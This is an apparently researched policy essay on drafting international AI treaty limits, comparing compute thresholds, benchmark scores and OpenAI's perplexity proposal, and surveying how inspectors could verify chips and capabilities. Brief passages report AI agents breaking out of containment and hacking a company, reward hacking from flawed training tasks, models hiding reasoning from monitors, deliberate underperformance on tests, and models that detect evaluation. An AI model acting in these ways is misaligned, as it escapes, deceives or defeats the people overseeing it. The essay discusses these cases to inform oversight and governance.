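Nesov also raised a point about arithmetic precision that treaty drafters could easily miss. Chips do more operations per second at low precision, so a given number of FLOP can represent quite different amounts of hardware. McCandlish's figure does not specify the precision. The 2023 executive order dealt with a similar gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's rule mentions only floating-point ones.

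McCandlish's argument about regulation is less secure where it relies on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked the company, and IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10^26 compute line left the incident outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". The law also defines which incidents developers must report, so the compute line may not be why the hack wasn't covered.

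Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects this threshold to cover more Claude models and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, the recommendation is at least not the most obviously self-serving one Anthropic could make.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, is mostly about limits based on pretraining loss, which have problems of their own. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in ability. If so, a developer might stay at the frontier without limiting the pace of its research or ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

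If that is right, a ban at 10^27 would not slow such a developer, and only the licensing rules below that limit would have any effect. A ban at 10^25 would probably still constrain the developer, because McCandlish expects more of the company's models to exceed it. According to the LessWrong post, the news is very bad for agreements that rely on checking compute.

Nesov was less alarmed. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. If so, a model of the same ability would still need about 10^26 FLOP, ten times a limit of 10^25. The reasoning is sound even though the inputs are guesses, because the limit should be compared with the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities, and an average Claude model is weak evidence of that.

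Kaplan also stressed that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data. This suggests a limit on a laboratory's total compute, or on the speed of its clusters, would stay effective longer than a limit on single training runs.

### Ways to make a compute limit last longer

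Supporters of compute thresholds know most of this, and many would use a threshold only as a first filter to select which models to test for danger. Ansari's *Beyond Training* takes this position and calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before.

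This defence suits the EU's rule because the regulator can follow up with tests and can add a model that the filter missed. It is much weaker for an agreement that simply forbids training above 10^25 FLOP, because no further checks follow and a dangerous model below the threshold is legal. A hurried agreement is more likely to contain the simple ban.

An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP *in 2024*. As methods improved, the compute needed to match that standard would have fallen, and the rule would have covered models trained with less compute. The final text replaced this wording with a fixed 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million, probably because the earlier wording depended on benchmarks and a developer could not have been certain in advance whether the law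 applied.

Closing legal loopholes is simpler. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators count fine-tuning (further training on selected data) once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They also recommend accounting for inference and for the compute saved by reusing or enlarging older models. Under their proposal, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP might count as if it had used 10^25.

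These corrections would stop developers from avoiding a limit in one step, but they would not slow algorithmic progress, so the limit would still become less effective over time. The corrections also depend on numbers that could go out of date. Pistillo and Villalobos say that current estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. An inspector would also need to know a model's ancestry, and a developer who had secretly trained on a rival's outputs would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

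Inference is the most awkward loophole to close. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference, but concedes that this makes the rule more complicated and less clear-cut. A limit on inference itself would be much harder to police under a treaty, because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

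Separate limits on post-training cover the stage where much of the recent progress has happened. MIRI's draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. SB 1047 was looser and would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 per cent of the main threshold.

Even a tenth may be too generous. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of models before and after fine-tuning that used less than 10 per cent of the original compute, and found that it could make a large difference, particularly on narrow tasks such as mathematics. They add that fine-tuning usually does little for general ability, which is somewhat reassuring about superintelligence but less so about a model fine-tuned for one dangerous purpose.

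Restricting research is the only one of these defences that slows the limit's decay. In the earlier example, cutting g from 60 to 3 would extend the limit's life from 7 months to 2.1 years, and cutting it to 1.5 would extend it to 5.7 years. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that undermines inspections, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

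Barnett sees one practical advantage in how relatively few people can advance the frontier, since a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract notice. The difficulties are larger. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and states that refuse to open their military data centers would probably refuse to open classified research programmes too. Published methods are almost impossible to take back. The slower rates in the example are more hopes than forecasts, because Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans on the rate of decay as a question for future work.

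A ban on research would also be among the hardest clauses to agree on quickly, because it would make ordinary scientific work illegal and governments would have to decide which work to prohibit. The ban would be aimed at human researchers, and Barnett expects such restrictions to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. McCandlish says that AI has begun to do more of the work on algorithms.

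## Capability limits that measure the wrong thing

Unlike a compute threshold, which limits the compute used to train an AI system, a capability definition specifies the abilities or test scores that bring a system under a treaty's rules. It therefore still applies when training takes less compute. If a treaty bans AI that can design a new pathogen, a model with that ability is illegal whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^23.

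It is hard to specify how anyone would recognise the ability. Drafters can describe it in words such as "superintelligence", name a test and a score, or use a number that developers measure during training. Negotiators in a hurry would find examples of each. MIRI has written a verbal definition, companies publish test scores with most new models, and OpenAI has recommended a training measure called perplexity since November 2026.

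### "Superintelligence" as a legal term

MIRI's *Tentative Draft*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines superintelligence as AI that could destroy humanity. Ministers could probably agree quickly to ban it, since hardly anyone wants such a system. But a developer could insist that its model was a research assistant with no such powers, and an inspector would struggle to show otherwise.

Article I of the draft cites uncertainty about when further progress would produce superintelligence as a reason to also ban activities that "materially advance" towards it. That phrase is not much more precise, so the draft ties it to specific limits in later articles, including the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

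The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so the parties only have to show that the run was too large and unapproved. Otherwise they would have to prove what the engineers meant to build, using documents and witnesses that a state with a secret project would not hand over.

This is sensible drafting, but the FLOP count would decide nearly every case rather than the definition, so the draft has the same weaknesses as any compute limit. A run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP does not trigger the presumption, however capable the resulting model is. Article I would still forbid building superintelligence that way, but the parties would again have to argue about what the model could do.

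Vague terms work better when an official has authority to apply them. Under the draft, states must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the agency can pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Nobody has defined "worrisome" either, but the agency's staff can examine the model and decide. A hurried agreement might well copy the ban but postpone creating the agency, leaving nobody to interpret the vague terms.

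The best argument for keeping a verbal ban is that it covers methods nobody has thought of yet. Whoever revises the numerical limits can also use it to see what those limits are for.

### Tests that wear out

A test score gives inspectors something to measure, but each test is informative only over a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the relationship between ability and score as an S-shaped curve. In its usual form, the curve is:

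score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is how steeply scores rise. If a = 1, a model scores 27 per cent when it is one unit below the test's difficulty and 73 per cent when it is one unit above. It scores 98.2 per cent at four units above and 99.8 per cent at six. The same two-unit improvement adds 46 points in the middle of the curve and less than two at the top.

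Leading models have reached the top of one test after another. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9 per cent when the exam came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 per cent without cheating.

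SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, lost its usefulness faster. It was released in August 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 93.9 per cent on it, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*. The same model scored 94.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65 per cent. By then, all the leading models scored between 91 and 95 per cent.

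Ministers negotiating a treaty would probably want to allow the models already on sale and forbid much stronger ones. If they used GPQA Diamond scores, they would have to set the limit in the last few points below a perfect score, where a model slightly better than today's and one far better would get almost the same score.

Negotiators could choose a harder test, but the hardest tests can also have serious faults. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, at 43 per cent in the three lower tiers and 40 per cent in the top one.

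A legal limit would also reverse developers' incentives. So far they have wanted their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want some models to do badly, and they could train those models to fail.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's results as a first step.

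Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The tester does this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent on average (strictly, a geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

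The table combines OpenAI's published log-perplexities with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests into one number. The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
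| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown to Anthropic |

Pachocki's proposed limits would use "perplexity and other measurements", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models well enough and had better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

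On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

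"Relative to people" is another standard stated in words. Perplexity does not obviously make it precise, because OpenAI's published scale has no point at which a model equals a person.

The case for perplexity is still a good one. In 机器之心's account, Pachocki gives four reasons:

- It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number.
- It does not reach a ceiling as easily as ordinary tests do.
- It can warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.
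- Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

Kaplan opposes basing a limit on the measure but calls it an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

OpenAI says that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI testing group METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate continues, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, so a limit meant to keep models out of that range would have to take effect very soon.

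These trends come from 13 models that OpenAI tested on text from its own codebase, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan and Pachocki agree that AI should not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, but they disagree about how to measure how close AI is to doing so. Both work for companies that the limits would bind, so the figures they released deserve more weight than their recommendations.

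Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also became more capable while their loss stayed constant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

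The index is Anthropic's own, and the company tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones. That matters for comparisons between the companies, but much less here, because the argument compares OpenAI's models with each other.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch's index, using each model's release date and the log-perplexity of its base model (the model after pretraining). The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 per cent of the progress did not depend on better text prediction (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per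 cent).

If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, and thinks halving the speed might still be worthwhile. Some of the open-weight models may also have learned from the outputs of stronger closed models. A worldwide limit would leave fewer new models of that kind to learn from, so progress under the limit could be slower than the result suggests.

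Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how training winds down, add other training objectives, or use a method that does not directly train the model to predict the next token. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product. Customers pay for what a model can do after post-training, and hardly any care about its pretraining loss. Lowering a score on tests of the finished model is harder, because the developer has to either sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

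Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

If a treaty capped pretraining, companies would probably use smaller base models and apply far more reinforcement learning to them. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into this later stage, where the limit would not apply. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground nuclear testing, which similarly became routine.

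Kaplan thinks the switch could make AI more dangerous. If a practice task's scoring is flawed, heavy reinforcement learning teaches the model to exploit the flaw. Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks, and Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour to faulty ones.

As evidence, Kaplan released scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

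This only weakly supports the objection. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and says Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour. The audits also compare larger and smaller base models, so they do not show what happens when a company gives a small one much more reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would encourage.

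Letting loss fall also carries a risk, because companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without writing anything down as their loss falls, so a limit on loss might help keep their reasoning readable. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the AI systems used as monitors will improve too. The disagreement is about whether hidden reasoning or badly aimed reinforcement learning is the greater danger, and neither company has published an experiment that compares them directly.

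### What would happen if a treaty adopted the number

Suppose ministers, after a disaster, copied the scale from OpenAI's post and banned any model with a log-perplexity below 0.80. Read literally, the ban would cover Anthropic's Claude 1, a model released in March 2023 with a loss of 0.313, but not o3. This result is absurd because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so their values aren't comparable.

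A treaty would therefore need a standard text and a standard unit. The unit is easier to set. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, and a limit that prohibited scores below 0.90 would apply only to the first. Ivanov corrected for this, and a treaty could do the same by averaging over characters.

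The parties would find it harder to agree on which text to use. They would all have to trust it, yet it would have to stay out of every company's training data. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to accept an American company's private code. A model trained mainly on Chinese would also do worse on English text, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. The type of text may matter less than critics fear, since Ivanov got much the same result with web pages, code and a mixture of other material.

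Even with these problems solved, the limit could have missed most of the progress of the past few years. If governments had been alarmed by GPT-4 in 2023 and set a limit at 0.90, just below that model's log-perplexity, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all have been legal. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all its progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

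But the same limit would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra, and probably the other models behind OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026. A perplexity limit would therefore have had little effect for three years, followed by a large one. Governments signing a treaty today could not know how much effect such a limit would have in the coming years, and the treaty itself would push companies towards post-training.

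Drafters could narrow the gap by limiting post-training as well. MIRI's draft does this by capping post-training compute, but an agreement that copied only the draft's perplexity threshold would leave post-training unrestricted.

Pachocki would loosen the limits only if companies showed that they understood and could monitor their models, but nobody has a settled test for either. Each company could use its own judgement in a voluntary arrangement, but under a treaty the United States and China might disagree for years about whether a company had met the condition.

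### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measures: a general score for the finished model (such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models.

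Anthropic has also adopted a rule that depends less on measuring ability. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A treaty could easily copy the waiting period, though someone would still have to decide which models count as frontier.

A general index directly addresses Kaplan's main objection, because it measures models after reinforcement learning. It is also less affected when tests become too easy for new models. Ho and colleagues' method jointly estimates the difficulty of about 40 tests and the ability of about 200 models, so an agency could add harder tests while keeping the same scale. A limit of, say, 180 points could in principle keep its meaning even after all the original tests had become too easy.

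The index still depends on how Epoch selects and adjusts results. Epoch takes each model's best result across different settings, adjusts for lucky guesses and known errors, and leaves out models with fewer than four results. These choices are reasonable for research, but under a treaty each of them could determine whether a model was legal.

Anthropic's version of the capabilities index builds on Epoch's method and adds hundreds of tests, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside reference page, its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A treaty that mentioned only "the capabilities index" would let the parties pick whichever version gave the lower number.

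Negotiators would also argue over which tests to include. Each government would prefer tests on which its own companies' models scored low and its rivals' scored high. A country with strong coding models, for example, would want less weight on coding. The formula would make this dispute harder to see but wouldn't settle it, because adding ten mathematics tests has much the same effect as giving mathematics more weight.

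A single index measures some dangers poorly. Ho and colleagues concede that treating ability as one number oversimplifies it. A model with a mediocre overall score could be exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and a government worried about cyberattacks would care only about that skill.

Separate limits for hacking, biology, evading monitors and AI research would suit a safety agreement better, with the rules applying to any model that crossed one of them. The parties would not have to agree on how to weight the four abilities in a combined score, but they would have to agree on four limits instead of one, and each limit would need a test on which the best models did not already score near the maximum. Negotiators with a few weeks might manage to set one or two limits, probably for whichever danger had caused the crisis.

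## Promises about capability that no one can check

Suppose negotiators did agree on a limit for hacking ability and found a good test for it. Each government would still have to decide whether the other was keeping its word. That depends on three things:

- whether the parties agree on what would count as a breach
- whether anyone outside could observe one
- whether other governments would believe the observers.

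Better drafting can make a promise clearer without making it possible to check. "No party will keep a copy of this model" is a clear clause, yet a party could keep a copy in a locked drawer for years without anyone finding it. If a defector reported the copy, the accused government could call the report a forgery, and the accusing government might not want to reveal how it knew.

### Why ability is harder to check than hardware

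A few factories make AI chips, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy without altering the original. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Companies also use models they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the company's internal models rule that out. A foreign government can buy access to a released model and test it, but it cannot test a model it does not know exists.

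A test result describes one version of a model on one day. The developer can later train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe what it would take for one country to test another's model. Inspectors would need to know that they had been given the right model, both sides would need to keep their secrets safe, and the tests would need to measure something that mattered. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both, may help. It could also confirm that the model being tested was the one in use. They expect simple versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They add that testing methods are too immature for inspectors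 to verify many important properties, even with perfect security.

The deletion of an AI model may be impossible to prove. Engineers can wipe a drive in front of inspectors, but copies may remain on other drives. When a government scraps missiles, inspectors can compare the wreckage with factory records, but nobody keeps a reliable record of how often people have copied a file.

Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring how people use a model by keeping its weights inside a data center with strong security and watching that data center closely. This would also help with deletion, but only if the security was in place before anyone copied the weights. An agreement signed after a disaster would probably come too late for the model that caused it.

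### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on checking AI capabilities comes from a study that Anthropic volunteered for. Between August and October 2026, the testing group METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers who could explain the figures, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and called its access unprecedented.

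Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. These terms may be reasonable between a company and a nonprofit that trust each other, but inspectors from a rival state who accepted them would be relying on figures from the party they were inspecting.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the scores, and Lorica notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

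A treaty might prohibit any AI system from doubling the pace of AI research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by a factor of 2. Privately, its central estimate was just under 2, and it said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Skilled assessors working with a cooperative company could not settle which side of such a line it was on.

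METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence might have helped competitors. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement more than they should.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

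Britain's government is friendly, and its AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic. China would be less likely than Britain to see the evidence, and would have more reason to doubt an American nonprofit's summary of it. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic, but no foreign government has that power.

A treaty could avoid the redactions, which Anthropic made to protect secrets from the public, by letting inspectors read everything and report in confidence to an agency. But the agency would mostly deal with companies and governments that had not invited it, and some of them would have something to hide.

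### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Most drafters try to avoid these problems by checking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this checking into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. For each task, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the compute level below which a checking method stops working.

Checks on chips in known buildings would combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of a sample of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center could use such checks to show that it had not carried out a large training run. It would keep a register of what its chips had done, let inspectors verify the entries, and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

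Inspectors would have to account for almost all of the chip time at a large site to rule out a forbidden run. In 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. That is half of the limit in MIRI's agreement. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP within the month.

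Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer who disguises the work.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips high-bandwidth connections to each other but only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this restriction.

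As a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten think the task is manageable even at low compute thresholds because inspectors monitor each chip individually, although a lower threshold means more sites and higher costs. They leave out consumer graphics cards and do not consider whether governments would tolerate these measures.

### Tracking new chips

The AI chip supply chain gives inspectors their best means of verification. It depends on TSMC, ASML and, for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An agency could track each chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored building and presume that any transfer outside the system was forbidden. It could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

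Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for some years at any compute threshold. Secret chip factories would become more practical if older, simpler chips were enough for dangerous training, but a factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the data center it supplied.

The obstacles here are mainly political. China, which is building up its own chip industry partly to escape American controls, would have to open its chip factories to inspectors. The United States would have to let a foreign agency keep records of where American chips went.

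### Finding hidden chips

Tracking covers only chips made after the agreement starts, and many already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had identified the buildings that held about 3 million of them (15 per cent), though it had looked only for large sites.

Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

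Satellites can find a large data center by its cooling equipment. They reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The last two columns of the table show how long each facility would take to complete a training run, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
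|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a building this small | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years |

A facility too small for satellites to detect could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but would need most of a year to break a limit of 10^25. This is awkward for drafters because the stricter limit lasts longer but is easier to break in secret.

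Electricity records have the same weakness. Probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Inspectors would also need the local power company to cooperate.

Finding hidden facilities is the first task to fail because the other two concern chips that inspectors already know about. If inspectors can't find hidden facilities, they monitor only the chips that governments choose to show them. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no measures for finding such facilities.

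The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one open-source study, whose image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be much better at finding data centers, but disguising the cooling equipment might improve a government's ability to hide them even more. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

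If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips rather than secret buildings for much the same reason, and because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. A rushed agreement might even help a little, since a government with only weeks to prepare would have less time to move its chips before declaring them.

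### Which checks work now

Governments could send inspectors to count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most other methods need years of work. In an April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature.

Two other studies, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), list many checks. The table shows which checks each study includes, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Its readiness estimates come mostly from Scher and Thiergart and from Ansari.

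| Check | Readiness | Included by |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centers | Usable now, if governments grant access | Both |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Likely to work, with strong precedents | Both |
| Satellite images | Usable now above about 10 MW | Both |
| Narrow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Harack and colleagues |
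| Repeat runs of declared work | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Baker and colleagues |
| Checks built into chips | Up to 4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread | Both |
| Cryptographic proof of what a chip trained | Among the least mature | Both |

Built-in checks could let a chip count its own operations, or prove its location by answering signals from several servers. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The location check works only if no one has extracted the chip's secret key, because another device could use the key to answer in its place.

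Ansari reports an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. After those 5.5 to 8 years, a fixed compute limit of 10^25 FLOP would probably no longer serve its purpose. Scher and Thiergart think it may be quicker to add a secure processor to existing chips, and one version might take less than two years to design and test.

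The required standard of security also affects the timetable. Nobody can build a chip that a major government could never break into. Ansari argues that inspectors only need to be able to detect tampering afterwards, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. This standard is sensible if detected tampering has consequences, but it helps less if the forbidden model can be trained in a month, before anyone notices.

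Governments do not yet check even the figures they already collect. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the revoked American order all relied on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical way to confirm the reports.

### Uneven compliance inside a signatory state

A government can sign in good faith and still fail to control its own companies or officials. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. A province whose economy depended on an AI laboratory might be just as protective of it, and the central government might not know.

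Democracies have the same problem in other forms. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that cut emissions only during official tests, and neither American nor European regulators noticed at first. An AI developer could do something similar with a model that detects when it is being tested.

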